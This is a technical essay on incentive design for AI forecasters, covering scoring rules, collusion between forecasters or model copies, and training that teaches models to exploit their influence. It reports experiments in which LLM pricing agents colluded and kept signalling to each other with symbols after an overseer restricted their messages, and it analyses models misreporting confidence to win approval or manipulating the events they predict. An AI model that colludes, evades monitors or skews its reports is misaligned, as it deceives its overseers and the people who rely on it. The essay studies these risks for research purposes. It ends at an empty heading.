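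Their other solution is to have a separate critic, rather than the agent doing the task, report the confidence. The developer trains the critic only on accuracy, so it gains nothing from approval. The critic needs as much information about the task as the agent has. Small errors also matter more for safety than its score would suggest. An error of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier penalty, but it can put a task whose true probability is within 0.1 of the threshold on the wrong side.

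A developer could also cancel the stake, as Boutilier proposed for the forecaster with a stake in the banquet hall. The developer sets the agent's reward, so it knows how much of the stake comes from that reward, whereas an employer can only guess what approval is worth to an employee. The developer could subtract that amount whenever the agent receives approval. The agent would then need some other incentive to do the task well, such as a reward on tasks that require no approval.

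The analysis by Lovén and colleagues assumes that the developer can score every confidence report, including those for actions that the overseer blocked. If blocked actions have no observable result, a critic has the same incentive to misreport as Othman and Sandholm's forecaster. If it receives a Brier penalty for each approved action and nothing for each blocked one, it can avoid all penalties by reporting low confidence in every action. Chen and colleagues' weighted scores could remove this incentive. The developer could run one in twenty blocked actions, chosen at random, in a test environment and multiply their penalties by twenty. The critic would then expect the same penalty for a given error whether or not the overseer approved the action, provided that actions have the same results in the test environment as in real use.

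## Collusion between forecasters

Zero-sum scoring and most of the other payment rules described so far assume that each forecaster tries to maximize its own score. Forecasters who agree to share their payments can earn more by misreporting together. This collusion can succeed even though everyone in the group knows the reports are false, whereas a bluff in a market works by misleading the other traders.

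Suppose a sponsor pays Alice and Bob separately by the Brier score. Alice believes an event has probability 0.4, and Bob believes 0.8. If both report 0.6 instead, their total penalty falls by 0.08 whether or not the event happens.

| Brier penalty | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Alice reports 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Bob reports 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Honest total | 0.40 | 0.80 |
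| Total if both report 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

Neither would do this alone, because each expects to lose 0.04 points by reporting 0.6. They both benefit only if they share their points afterward. If the event happens, Alice gains 0.20 from the switch and Bob loses 0.12, so she gives him 0.16. If it does not, Bob gains 0.28 and Alice loses 0.20, so he gives her 0.24. Either way, each ends up with 0.04 points more than they would have had by reporting honestly.

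### Why averaging pays

The Brier penalty is a convex function of the report, so a large error and a small one add up to a larger penalty than two errors of average size. If every member of a group reports the group's mean belief instead of their own, their total penalty falls by the sum of the squared distances between their beliefs and that mean. Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, point out that two forecasters who believe 0.2 and 0.8 therefore reduce their total penalty by nine times as much as two who believe 0.4 and 0.6.

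Simon French noticed in the 1980s that forecasters can collude for a sure gain. According to *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020), he showed that this is possible under every scoring rule whose score is a concave function of the report, such as the Brier score. Chun and Shachter extended the result to every strictly proper rule for a yes/no event and called the sure gain "arbitrage".

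The tangent picture of proper scoring rules shows why all of them allow this collusion. Each report earns the tangent to the convex function G at that report. The average of the tangents at Alice's and Bob's beliefs is a straight line that lies below G everywhere. Let q be the report whose tangent is parallel to this line. The tangent at q touches G, so it lies above the average line, by the same amount at both outcomes. If Alice and Bob both report q, their average score rises by that amount whichever outcome occurs. For the Brier score, q is the mean of their beliefs. For the log score, q is about 0.62, the probability whose log odds are the average of theirs, and their total gain is 0.184.

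### What the sponsor loses

The sponsor pays more for less information. Reports of 0.4 and 0.8 would have shown that the experts disagree, which might be a reason to consult a third expert or ask what Bob knows that Alice does not. Two reports of 0.6 look like a consensus, and the sponsor can't tell from them which expert is more accurate.

In this example, the false reports leave the simple average unchanged, but they can distort a weighted average. If a sponsor trusts Bob's judgment three times as much as Alice's, its forecast is 0.7 with honest reports and 0.6 with the false ones. Alice and Bob could also shift the simple average, because any common report between about 0.553 and 0.632 gives them a sure gain.

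Matching reports do not prove collusion, since experts who compare their evidence may honestly agree. Freeman and colleagues note that forecasting projects often put people in teams to discuss questions. Discussion can improve accuracy, but it also gives them the chance to collude. Forecasters can also take part in such a scheme without knowing it. In an example from Chun and Shachter, a web portal collects honest forecasts and pays its users what those forecasts would have earned. It then submits an average in their names and keeps the difference. With Alice and Bob as users, the portal earns 0.08 points without having any information about the event.

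### Which coalitions zero-sum scoring stops

Zero-sum scoring stops a coalition of everyone from making a sure gain, because the payments always add up to zero. Chun and Shachter prove that it does not stop smaller coalitions. If k of n forecasters collude, they keep a share

(n − k)/(n − 1)

of what they would have gained under separate payments, and the honest outsiders pay for it. Alice and Bob gain nothing if they are the only forecasters. If Carol joins as an honest third, they gain 0.04 points at her expense, and in a group of ten they gain 0.071. Chun and Shachter calculate that in a large group the most profitable coalition contains half of the forecasters.

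A coalition of all the forecasters can still have other reasons to misreport. In the earlier example of two plans, Alice and Bob neither gain nor lose by agreeing to underrate the better plan, so even a slight shared interest in the worse plan would make the agreement worthwhile. Each could still gain by breaking it, but a large enough penalty, agreed in advance, removes that incentive.

Market scoring rules are also vulnerable to collusion, though under narrower conditions. Chun and Shachter show that a coalition of traders makes a sure gain if an outsider trades just before each member and the outsiders do not react to the members' trades. If Bob trades immediately after Alice, her report cancels out of their combined payment, so there is no pair of scores to average.

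### Making payments depend on everyone's reports

Chun and Shachter considered all contract functions, which are rules that pay several forecasters at once and may base each payment on everyone's reports. They thought it unlikely that any strictly proper contract function could prevent sure gains.

Freeman and colleagues found a partial answer, a contract function that derives every forecaster's payment from one convex curve. The curve is a high even power of the difference between the sum of the reports and n/2, where n is the number of forecasters. A group gains nothing by colluding if the sum of its reports stays the same, and it loses under one of the two outcomes if the sum changes. The proof requires every report to stay at least ε away from 0 and 1, and the power to exceed (n + 2)/(2ε). With five forecasters and reports between 0.1 and 0.9, the power must be above 35, and they estimate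 that payments could reach about 10¹³. The sponsor can scale the payments down, but then forecasters have almost nothing at stake when the average report is near 0.5.

They also offer a cheaper design that relaxes strict properness. It pays each forecaster a fixed amount for being on the right side of 0.5, plus a small payment based on the score of the group's median report. Alice and Bob are on opposite sides of 0.5, so exactly one of them collects the fixed amount. If both report 0.6, either both collect it or neither does, so they trade a sure gain for a gamble. The median payment gives each forecaster a reason to report an exact probability, but only if their report might affect the median.

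Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, solved the full problem. For a yes/no event with m forecasters, and in the units used here, forecaster i receives

(m − 1)² × B₋ᵢ − Bᵢ + a × P₋ᵢ.

Bᵢ is the forecaster's own Brier penalty, and B₋ᵢ is the Brier penalty of the average of the others' reports. P₋ᵢ is the average probability that the others gave to the outcome that occurred. The constant a must be below 0 or at least 2(m − 1)². The forecaster's own report affects only Bᵢ, so the contract is strictly proper.

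The first two terms make it useless to average reports. Let eᵢ be the gap between forecaster i's report and the outcome, and let E be the sum of everyone's gaps. The two terms then equal

(E − eᵢ)² − eᵢ² = E(E − 2eᵢ).

If the outsiders' reports are fixed, a coalition's total depends only on the sum of its members' gaps. Moving from 0.4 and 0.8 to 0.6 and 0.6 leaves that sum unchanged, so Alice and Bob gain nothing.

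The last term ensures that a coalition that changes its average report loses under at least one outcome. Suppose Carol reports 0.5 and a is just below 0. If Alice and Bob both report 0.7, their total payment falls by about 0.2 if the event happens and rises by about 0.2 if it does not. The first two terms alone would have the same effect except when all but two of the forecasters are certain of the same outcome, so a sponsor that accepts only reports strictly between 0 and 1 can set a to 0. With two forecasters, this reduces to zero-sum scoring.

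The contract would be awkward to use. With ten forecasters, pay would depend mostly on colleagues' mistakes, because the contract multiplies the penalty on the others' average by 81, while a forecaster's own accuracy is worth at most one point. If a is near 0, a forecaster could gain more by misleading a colleague than by improving their own forecast. Setting a to at least 2(m − 1)² lets forecasters profit from their colleagues' accuracy instead, but adds a term worth up to 162 points. The sponsor can shrink all the payments, but this weakens the reward for accuracy in the same proportion.

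### Forecasters who already agree

The contract rules out certain gains from collusion, but forecasters may still collude for an expected gain. Neyman gives an extreme example in which every forecaster is sure that an event will happen and a is just below 0. If they all report honestly, they expect to earn slightly less than 0 points. If three of them report that the event will not happen, each expects to earn 3 points.

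Less confident forecasters have the same incentive. The table shows the score each of three forecasters expects if they all believe the probability is 0.7 and make the same report.

| Payment rule | All report 0 | All report 0.7 | All report 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Brier scores | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.30 |
| Zero-sum scoring | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden, a just below 0 | 2.10 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
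| Neyman and Roughgarden, a = 8 | 4.50 | 5.27 | 6.50 |

Forecasters who share a belief have no reason to collude under separate Brier scores, because honest reports maximize the group's expected total. The contract that protects the sponsor against Alice and Bob gives this group a reason to lie. The group's expected payment under that contract is a convex function of the common report, so the group always does best by reporting 0 or 1.

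Neyman also proves that if every member expects a joint misreport to raise the group's total, the members can divide the money so that each expects to gain. They pay each member what that member would have earned if everyone had reported honestly, plus an equal share of the difference between the group's actual total and its total under honest reports. The thesis leaves open whether any strictly proper contract prevents this kind of collusion.

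Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, claims to answer that question by pairing forecasters at random and paying each the difference between their own score and their partner's. The proof covers only colluders paired with each other. In a group of four, Alice and Bob are paired with outsiders two times in three, and they then gain the full 0.08 points. When they are paired with each other, they lose nothing. Each forecaster's average payment over the possible pairings is the same as under zero-sum scoring, so the same coalitions profit. This is also true of Edwards' second design, which arranges the forecasters in a random ring.

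### Coordination without messages

Companies can keep prices high without agreeing to, because each expects the others to retaliate if it cuts its price. Economists call this tacit collusion. Whether forecasters could collude this way over many rounds depends on how the sponsor pays them.

Under separate Brier scores, no forecaster's report affects anyone else's payment, so forecasters cannot use their reports to retaliate. Alice and Bob's scheme requires transfers of money. Under zero-sum scoring, a group earns the same total whether everyone lies or everyone is honest. A threat to return to honesty therefore deters no one, unless the forecasters share some interest outside the score.

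The threat does work under Neyman and Roughgarden's contract. Suppose the three forecasters who believe 0.7, with a just below 0, face a similar question each round and can see one another's past reports. If all report 0, each expects 2.10 points a round. One who reports honestly while the others lie expects 2.59 that round, but if the others respond by reporting honestly from then on, each expects only 0.63 a round. Continuing to lie therefore gives each forecaster a higher expected total if there is always at least a 25% chance of another round.

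### Copies of one model

Developers may take several forecasts from copies of one language model, or use two copies to score each other. Exact copies with the same evidence should have the same belief, so they lack the disagreement needed to collude for a sure gain. Random variation may lead one copy to report 0.55 and another 0.65, but averaging the reports only gives a steadier estimate of what the model believes. If the copies read different documents, they can disagree as much as Alice and Bob do, and can then collude for a sure gain.

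Copies also share errors. If a model tends to report 0.5 where the evidence supports 0.25, ten copies of it will appear to agree on 0.5 without any collusion. Under zero-sum scoring they all receive zero. Any one of them could gain by correcting the error, but none of them detects it. A sponsor should therefore treat agreement between copies as much weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasters.

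Shared aims would be a more serious problem. Alice and Bob need an agreement about money because each wants a larger share, but copies that care only about their combined score need no such agreement. Zero-sum scoring gives these copies no reason to be honest, because their combined score is zero whatever they report. In the two-plan example, one copy's gain from breaking the joint lie would equal the other's loss. Any other aim the copies share would therefore decide what they report. They might not need to communicate either, if each expects the other to reason the same way.

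Forecasters that are copies of each other do not necessarily share an aim, because what they pursue depends on how the developer trained them. In Hudson's experiments, zero-sum competition between identical copies prevented manipulation.

A third, independent forecaster can expose a joint lie by the two copies. If it reports honestly on the better plan and the decision maker acts on the most favorable forecast, it outscores both copies. But the coalition then no longer includes every forecaster, so if the copies have different evidence, they can make a sure gain at the third forecaster's expense.

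### Experiments in which language models set prices

Much of the experimental evidence on collusion between language models comes from markets for goods. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulated an auction in which five buyers and five sellers could all change their offers over 30 rounds. Each lot of metal was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, and everyone could trade one lot per round. In the basic version, all the agents ran on GPT-4.1 and the sellers could send one another a message each round.

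The experiment also varied the model, added an overseer that read the sellers' messages, and added a note in which the company's chief executive threatened to decommission agents that did not keep their profit margins up.

| Condition | Average trade price | Total seller profit |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers can send messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Sellers cannot send messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| All sellers GPT-4.1 | $91.44 | $603 |
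| All sellers Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $88.63 | $536 |
| Three GPT-4.1 and two Claude sellers | $89.37 | $638 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, an overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Another language model read the sellers' private reasoning and found significantly more attempts to coordinate when they could send messages. Their asking prices also became more alike. But they did not clearly profit from colluding. The difference in trade prices was within the margin of error and, judging by the averages, sellers who could send messages sold only a little over half as many lots. Groups of identical models did not clearly earn more than mixed groups. Pressure had the clearest effect on prices, outweighing the overseer's influence. When the overseer detected collusion, messages were limited to five characters,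 but some sellers kept signaling with symbols such as a downward arrow.

Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price, but any price between $80 and $100 would have balanced supply and demand in this market. More broadly, a high price is not enough to show that agents colluded, because they can miss the competitive price even when they have no way to send messages. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) ran auctions without messaging, each with 11 buyers and 11 sellers and a competitive price of $2.00. By the fifth round, prices averaged $1.82 with GPT-5.4, $2.13 with a smaller version of it and $2.24 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with $2.03 in a classic experiment with people.

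Other experiments address this objection by examining the agents' behavior. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms run by GPT-4 chose how much to produce and invest, and kept prices above the competitive benchmark. They also chose the most profitable level of investment in 99.8% of decisions, so poor arithmetic is an unlikely explanation for the high prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier work by Fish and others in which pricing agents avoided cutting prices partly because they expected retaliation. When prices did fall, rivals responded in ways that resembled punishment.

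Similar agents may collude more easily. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that matched pairs of patient agents kept prices high without an agreement, and that differences between agents generally weakened this collusion. A difference in model size did not, because the smaller model could follow the larger one's price. Optimization can also strengthen collusion. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), agents with prompts tuned for profit colluded more stably than untuned agents, even in new markets.

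These experiments provide indirect evidence about forecasting. Their agents set prices or quantities, and a rival's price directly affects a seller's profit, whereas under separate Brier scores another forecaster's report doesn't affect one's own payment. The results are most relevant to contracts that link forecasters' payments, where retaliation is possible. A direct test would give copies of a model different evidence, pay them by a proper score and let them share the proceeds. If their reports moved closer together than their combined evidence justified, that would suggest the collusion that Chun and Shachter described.

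## Which training procedures teach a model to exploit its influence

A forecaster whose published forecasts move events can often raise its score by misreporting. A trained model will not necessarily do so, because it learns only what its training reinforces. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive *present* if some behavior would raise the score, *revealed* if the learning algorithm would produce that behavior given enough capacity and experience, and *pursued* if the trained model behaves that way. Two algorithms that train on the same score can therefore differ in whether they produce a forecaster that misreports.

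### Stable and optimal forecasts

Let f(p) again be the probability of the event once the forecaster publishes p. A forecast p* is performatively stable if it is the best reply to the world it produced:

S(p*, f(p*)) ≥ S(p, f(p*)) for every p.

The probability of the event stays at f(p*) while the report varies. Under a strictly proper rule, the best report is then f(p*) itself, so a forecast is stable exactly when it is a fixed point. For a performatively optimal forecast, the probability changes along with the report:

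S(p*, f(p*)) ≥ S(p, f(p)) for every p.

In the earlier example, where f(p) = 0.64 + 0.2p, the stable forecast is 0.8 and the optimal one under the Brier score is 0.9. Reporting 0.9 would make the true probability 0.82. A forecaster that treated this probability as fixed would change its report to 0.82, which would lower the true probability to 0.804. Further corrections would bring the forecast toward 0.8.

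Kehrenberg and colleagues note that repeated correction usually finds a stable point quickly if the world responds smoothly, while an optimal point is usually much harder to find. They prefer the optimum because it has the lowest loss, but someone who wants honest probabilities would prefer the stable point.

The table shows where common procedures lead in the example.

| Procedure | Can influence raise the score? | Resulting forecast |
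|---|---|---|
| Training on events that had already resolved | No | Depends on how the model generalizes |
| Retraining on the outcomes of each published forecast | Yes, but each fit takes the outcomes as given | 0.8 |
| Gradient steps that treat the outcome as fixed | Yes, but the gradient omits this effect | 0.8 |
| Gradient steps through a model of f | Yes | 0.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on published forecasts | Yes | 0.9 |
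| Search at run time for the best expected score | Yes, by the model's own estimate | 0.9 |
| Selection among models by their live scores | Yes | Toward 0.9 |

### Retraining on fresh outcomes

Suppose a developer publishes a forecast, observes many outcomes and fits the model to them before publishing again. Each new forecast then equals the probability that the previous forecast produced. In the example, the forecasts start at 0.5, move to 0.74, 0.788 and 0.798, and approach 0.8. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this process converges from any starting point if a change in the forecast always produces a proportionally smaller change in the probability. The developer never compares the outcomes that different forecasts would have produced, so the model never learns that 0.9 would score better.

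Retraining can also fail to settle on a stable forecast. In the earlier Covid-19 example, a forecast above 0.5 triggers social distancing. A forecast of 0 is followed by an outbreak, so the retrained model forecasts 1. That prevents the next outbreak, so the model returns to 0, and every forecast is completely wrong. If the developer took small gradient steps, the forecast would hover around 0.5 and about half of the outbreaks would happen. The forecasts would look calibrated, although the true probability was 0 or 1 each time. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites earlier work showing that naive updating can make a model worse when outcomes react to its predictions, a particular concern in healthcare.

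A similar process can occur without changing the model's weights. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes operators who keep asking a predictor the same question while it receives updated data, including its last answer. The answers change until the predictor reaches a fixed point, without searching for one.

### What the gradient leaves out

The slope of the expected score S(p, f(p)) has two parts:

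G″(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)G′(p).

The first part is the effect of changing the report while the event's probability stays fixed, and the second is the effect of changing that probability. Ordinary gradient training on observed outcomes uses only the first part. When the algorithm computes the gradient, the outcome is already recorded as a 0 or a 1, so the calculation leaves out any effect the report had on it. Programmers can also impose this restriction with a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as constant.

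In the example, the first part of the slope is 0 at a forecast of 0.8, and the second part is 0.12. Ordinary training follows only the first part, so it stays at 0.8. Training on the full slope moves the forecast up to 0.9, where the parts are −0.16 and 0.16 and cancel out. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that training on the first part alone converges to a fixed point if it starts nearby, the steps are small, and the forecast's influence is weak enough. A developer who can simulate how people respond to forecasts can include the second part, as Hudson did in the experiments on decision-making.

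Some learning algorithms guarantee low regret, meaning that on average they do almost as well as some standard of comparison. Whether this implies honesty depends on the standard. Oesterheld and colleagues compare the forecaster with an expert who sees each published forecast p, reports f(p), and is scored on the same outcomes. They prove that, under mild conditions, average regret goes to zero if and only if the average gap between p and f(p) does. The forecasts may keep moving between several fixed points, but if they converge, the limit is a fixed point.

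By this standard, always reporting 0.9 in the example has a regret of 0.0064 per round, and always reporting 0.8 has none. Jagadeesan and others instead count the score each alternative forecast would have received if it had been made and had influenced the outcome. By that standard, always reporting 0.8 has a regret of 0.006 per round, and always reporting 0.9 has none. A developer who chooses an algorithm for its no-regret guarantee therefore needs to check which kind of regret the guarantee covers.

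### Learning by trial and error

Hudson lists four pathways by which a model could come to exploit its influence even though nobody runs a gradient through the effect of its forecasts:

- The model searches over possible forecasts and chooses by expected score.
- Selection pressures other than gradient descent, such as economic competition, favor models that exploit their influence.
- A model trained on historical data generalizes this way when it knows that its forecasts can affect events.
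- Developers build powerful models by some process other than gradient-based updating.

Reinforcement learning can have the same result. In a policy gradient method, the model tries different forecasts, and training reinforces the ones that score well. If the model publishes 0.8 on some questions and 0.9 on similar ones, the average penalties are 0.160 and 0.154, so training reinforces 0.9. The model doesn't need to know f, because the scores already include the forecast's effect on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that Q-learning, which estimates the score of each possible forecast and picks the best, also leads to the performative optimum.

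A model would take a long time to learn to exploit weak influence. In the example, the developer would need about 17,000 published forecasts of each value before the score difference of 0.006 was twice its standard error. If the outcome's probability moved by 30% of any change in the forecast instead of 20%, the best report would be 1, and about 1,800 forecasts of each value would show its advantage over 0.8.

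The result also depends on which forecasts share an outcome. Suppose the developer samples eight forecasts for a question, publishes one at random and scores all eight on what happens. A more predictable outcome benefits the whole group, so the algorithm cancels this benefit when it subtracts the group's average score. Training then rewards only matching the probability that the published forecast produced, so under the Brier score it leads to the fixed point. If each forecast instead goes to a different audience and has its own outcome, training rewards influence again.

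Publishing an average of several forecasts also weakens the incentive. Oesterheld and colleagues model a market in which each trader earns its own proper score and the reports affect the event only through their weighted average. The smaller a trader's weight, the closer its best report is to the true probability. In the example, ten equally weighted traders each report about 0.808, and the true probability becomes 0.802. The same should hold for ten separately rewarded models, unless they coordinate.

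**Search at run time** does not require training on published forecasts. A model that can predict people's reactions could estimate the score each candidate forecast would get if published, then report the one with the best score. If its estimates are right, that forecast is the performative optimum. Software that instead looks for a forecast matching what the model predicts would happen after its publication finds a fixed point.

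**Selection among models** can reward influence even if the gradients used to train them ignored it. A developer who compares versions by their scores on live, published forecasts will tend to keep one that exaggerates in ways that raise its score. Oesterheld and colleagues describe the same problem in searches over training settings, where selecting for total score during deployment favors learning algorithms that optimize the forecast together with its effect on the outcome. Comparing the versions on the same past events avoids this.

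A model can also learn to exploit its influence from old data if the data includes the forecasts that people saw and the scores those forecasts earned. A model trained to imitate the highest-scoring published forecasts would learn that a forecast of 0.9 scores higher than one of 0.8.

### The 2020 experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues built "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its algorithm reveals. They compared ordinary training with population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, population-based training replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of learners from the best 20% and randomly perturbs every learner's settings.

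In the first test, a learner predicted two random numbers, each with a mean of zero, and its loss was the squared error. The best prediction for both was zero. But if the learner predicted more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other became perfectly predictable on the next step. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to make the higher prediction, but those trained with population-based training and a large population often did.

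The second test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent played against its own previous move. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

| Current move | Reward if it last defected | Reward if it last cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cooperate | −1 | 0 |

In an experiment by Krueger and colleagues, defecting always raises the current reward by half a point and lowers the next round's reward by a full point. They set the learning algorithm to maximize only the current reward, so an agent that behaved as intended would defect. An agent that cooperated was giving up current reward to improve its own future situation. Agents trained with ordinary policy gradients defected, but agents trained with population-based training often learned to cooperate.

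A longer horizon explains part of this, since selection after several rounds favors agents whose earlier moves left them better off. But population-based training also failed when selection happened after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection still favored cooperators because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time, so cooperators tend to have higher rewards. Q-learning has the same weakness. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time, even though it used only the current reward and involved no selection between agents.

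A possible remedy is context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that each learner's investment benefits whichever learner arrives next. This reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, although cooperation still reached 20% in some cases with ten learners and selection after every round.

It did not work well in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation. A small network predicted which articles users would click, and showing an article changed users' interests and their likelihood of returning. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed users faster and changed their interests more. At the same level of performance, it caused more shift than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and less when accuracy was below that.

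These experiments show that changing the algorithm can expose an incentive even when the performance measure stays the same. However, the learners were very small, and in both unit tests the benefit of influence came at a later step. A published forecast can affect its own outcome, in which case the benefit comes in the score for that same forecast. Using an algorithm that considers only the current reward then doesn't prevent a model from learning to exploit its influence, and the policy gradient agents that passed the second test could still learn to report 0.9 in the forecasting example.

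### Does a model trained on the past learn to manipulate?

Most of the disagreement is about whether models that learn only from events that resolved before training will exploit their influence. None of their training forecasts could affect an outcome, so training never rewarded manipulation. *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, published by Demski in October 2019, raised the question with a story about a machine that predicts everything from the weather to politics. The story grew out of Demski's work on partial agency, the idea that a system may optimize some effects of its outputs and not others. Such a predictor would fit its forecasts to the world but would not steer events to make them come true.

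*Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, explains why training on past data might produce a predictor that looks for fixed points. The model learns how the world works and learns to match its forecasts to its beliefs. It may never learn to optimize outcomes, because doing so gives no advantage on the training data. Suppose it is then deployed and understands that its forecast will change the event. It revises the forecast to match its belief, but each revision also changes the belief, so the two can agree only at a fixed point. Treutlein and Hudson consider this safer than maximizing the score, because the forecast is honest and the model does not choose among fixed points to serve a goal. They still warn that looking for a fixed point can influence events in harmful ways.

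Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, reply that historical data gives a model no reason to account for its own influence, but also no reason to ignore it, since the data contains no case in which a forecast should have affected the world and did not. Historical text does contain people reasoning about how others will react to their predictions, and a model could learn this reasoning and apply it to itself. It might then choose forecasts that make the world easier to predict. In their example, a model whose forecasts guide trading predicts that the stock market will fall, which gives even people who dislike the forecast a reason to sell, and the resulting sales make the market fall.

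Hubinger and colleagues think training could plausibly produce a model that tries to maximize accuracy, but they do not assume that it generally will. They worry more about a model that pursues some unknown aim. They would prefer a predictor that ignores the effects of its forecasts, but doubt that training would reliably produce one. It is hard even to specify everything the model should ignore, because a forecast can affect events through readers, through other AI systems that anticipate it, and by changing which questions people ask next.

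Bengio and colleagues make the most developed recent argument on the other side. Their Scientist AI design uses what they call consequence-invariant training, in which every update depends only on a fixed dataset and the model's prior. Developers may not train the model on the results of published forecasts, including by reinforcement learning, or use those results to select later models. The design also labels most text as something a particular source said, so that the model treats people's goals as facts to explain and does not adopt them.

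Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate that harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such patterns are rare among the models training could start from, and that training does not reward them. The proof does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and the paper specifies what the labeling system must do but does not provide a working one.

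Both sides can agree that training on the past does not reward manipulation. But many methods fit the past equally well, and the two sides disagree about which one a model will learn. One of the proof's explicit assumptions is that dangerous predictors are rare. They might be less rare than assumed if a single simple rule, such as choosing the forecast that will look most accurate, could produce coordinated errors on many questions.

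The argument is also little reassurance about today's language models. Bengio and colleagues believe that training on human text can lead a model to imitate human drives, and that training on human feedback rewards answers for their effect on raters. A model may therefore have already learned to influence people before it is trained to forecast, even if that later training uses only resolved events.

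Experimental evidence from 2026 is indirect. Galanis's trading agents showed no sign of concealing information for later profit. This weakly supports the view that models do not exploit an incentive they were never trained on, since the agents may have lacked the skill. In Lovén and colleagues' experiment, exaggerated confidence earned approval but did not change the event being forecast. Good calibration on resolved questions also cannot show whether a model exploits its influence, because no forecast can affect events that have already happened.

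### A test that would separate the explanations

A useful test would vary how much a forecast influences the event and measure how the model's report changes. Hubinger and colleagues describe a simple version, which compares a model's answers when it is told that people will follow them with its answers when it is told that people will ignore them. Another version would specify the influence exactly. Suppose an event has probability 0.7 if nobody publishes a forecast and 0.8 + α(p − 0.8) if someone publishes p. The fixed point is 0.8 for every value of α in the table.

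| Influence α | Model ignores publication | Model reports the fixed point | Model maximizes its expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

At α = 0.2, a model that ignores publication reports 0.70 when the true probability is 0.78, and a model that maximizes its score reports 0.90 when the true probability is 0.82. Both are wrong by 0.08, so finding the cause of the error requires comparing reports at different values of α. An ordinary overconfident model would exaggerate in every row, while a model that maximizes its score would report less than 0.8 when people push against the forecast.

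Moving the fixed point to 0.2 would help separate a preference for accuracy from a preference about the event. With α = 0.2, a model with a preference for accuracy would report 0.1, which makes the event less likely and the outcome more predictable. A model with a preference for the event happening would report more than 0.2.

The experimenter should also ask the model separately what would happen after each forecast, because a model must be able to predict its influence to exploit it. The instructions should not tell the model to maximize its score, or the test would measure how well it follows instructions. Bengio and colleagues note that some models can recognize an evaluation and change their behavior, so the questions would have to resemble normal use.

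To isolate the effect of training, a developer could give the test to copies of one language model trained on the same score in different ways. The training could use resolved events, reinforcement learning in a simulation where published forecasts have effects, or selection on live scores. If only the copies whose forecasts were published during training responded to α as the last column predicts, that would support Treutlein and Hudson's view. If the copy trained on resolved events also responded that way, that would support Hubinger and colleagues' concern, unless the original model already did.

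Outside a simulation, the developer does not know f. *Actions Have Consequences* proposes intervention testing to detect whether predictions affect outcomes. One simple intervention is to add small random changes to some published forecasts and see whether the outcomes shift with them. This would reveal how much influence the forecasts have, but the developer would have to publish some slightly false forecasts.

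## How training algorithms can change the forecast that is rewarded

A model that trains only on events that have already resolved cannot gain by influencing them, but its training can still reward a false probability. Most reinforcement learning algorithms adjust the score before using it, and some adjustments give the highest reward to a false probability, even if the model has no strategy.

### Training on resolved questions

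Developers train forecasting models on questions whose answers they know and the model does not. For example, Turtel and colleagues asked a model whether the Trump administration would announce an end to its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026. The model saw only news published by January 15, and later articles provided the answer.

Some developers let the model find its own evidence. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions and filtered out web search results published after each question's cutoff date. The model's calibration improved by 30–40%, and it learned to make 2.25 searches per forecast instead of 3.8.

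Both groups used versions of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to the same question. It has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers, often 8 or 16, each with its own reasoning and probability.
2. The developer scores every answer against the actual outcome.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. The standard version then divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
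4. Training makes answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely.

Subtracting the average score preserves the incentive to be honest because, as in zero-sum scoring, an answer cannot change the other answers' scores. The average also includes the answer's own score, but Ye and colleagues prove that this only shrinks the expected update, to 7/8 of its size in a group of eight.

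Dividing by the standard deviation is also fairly harmless on mathematics problems, where an answer is either right or wrong. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), it changes how much each problem counts and can help a model make progress on the hardest ones. It does not change which answer to a given problem is best. In forecasting, however, the same evidence can precede different outcomes, and the division gives those outcomes the wrong weights.

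### Why dividing by the standard deviation favors exaggeration

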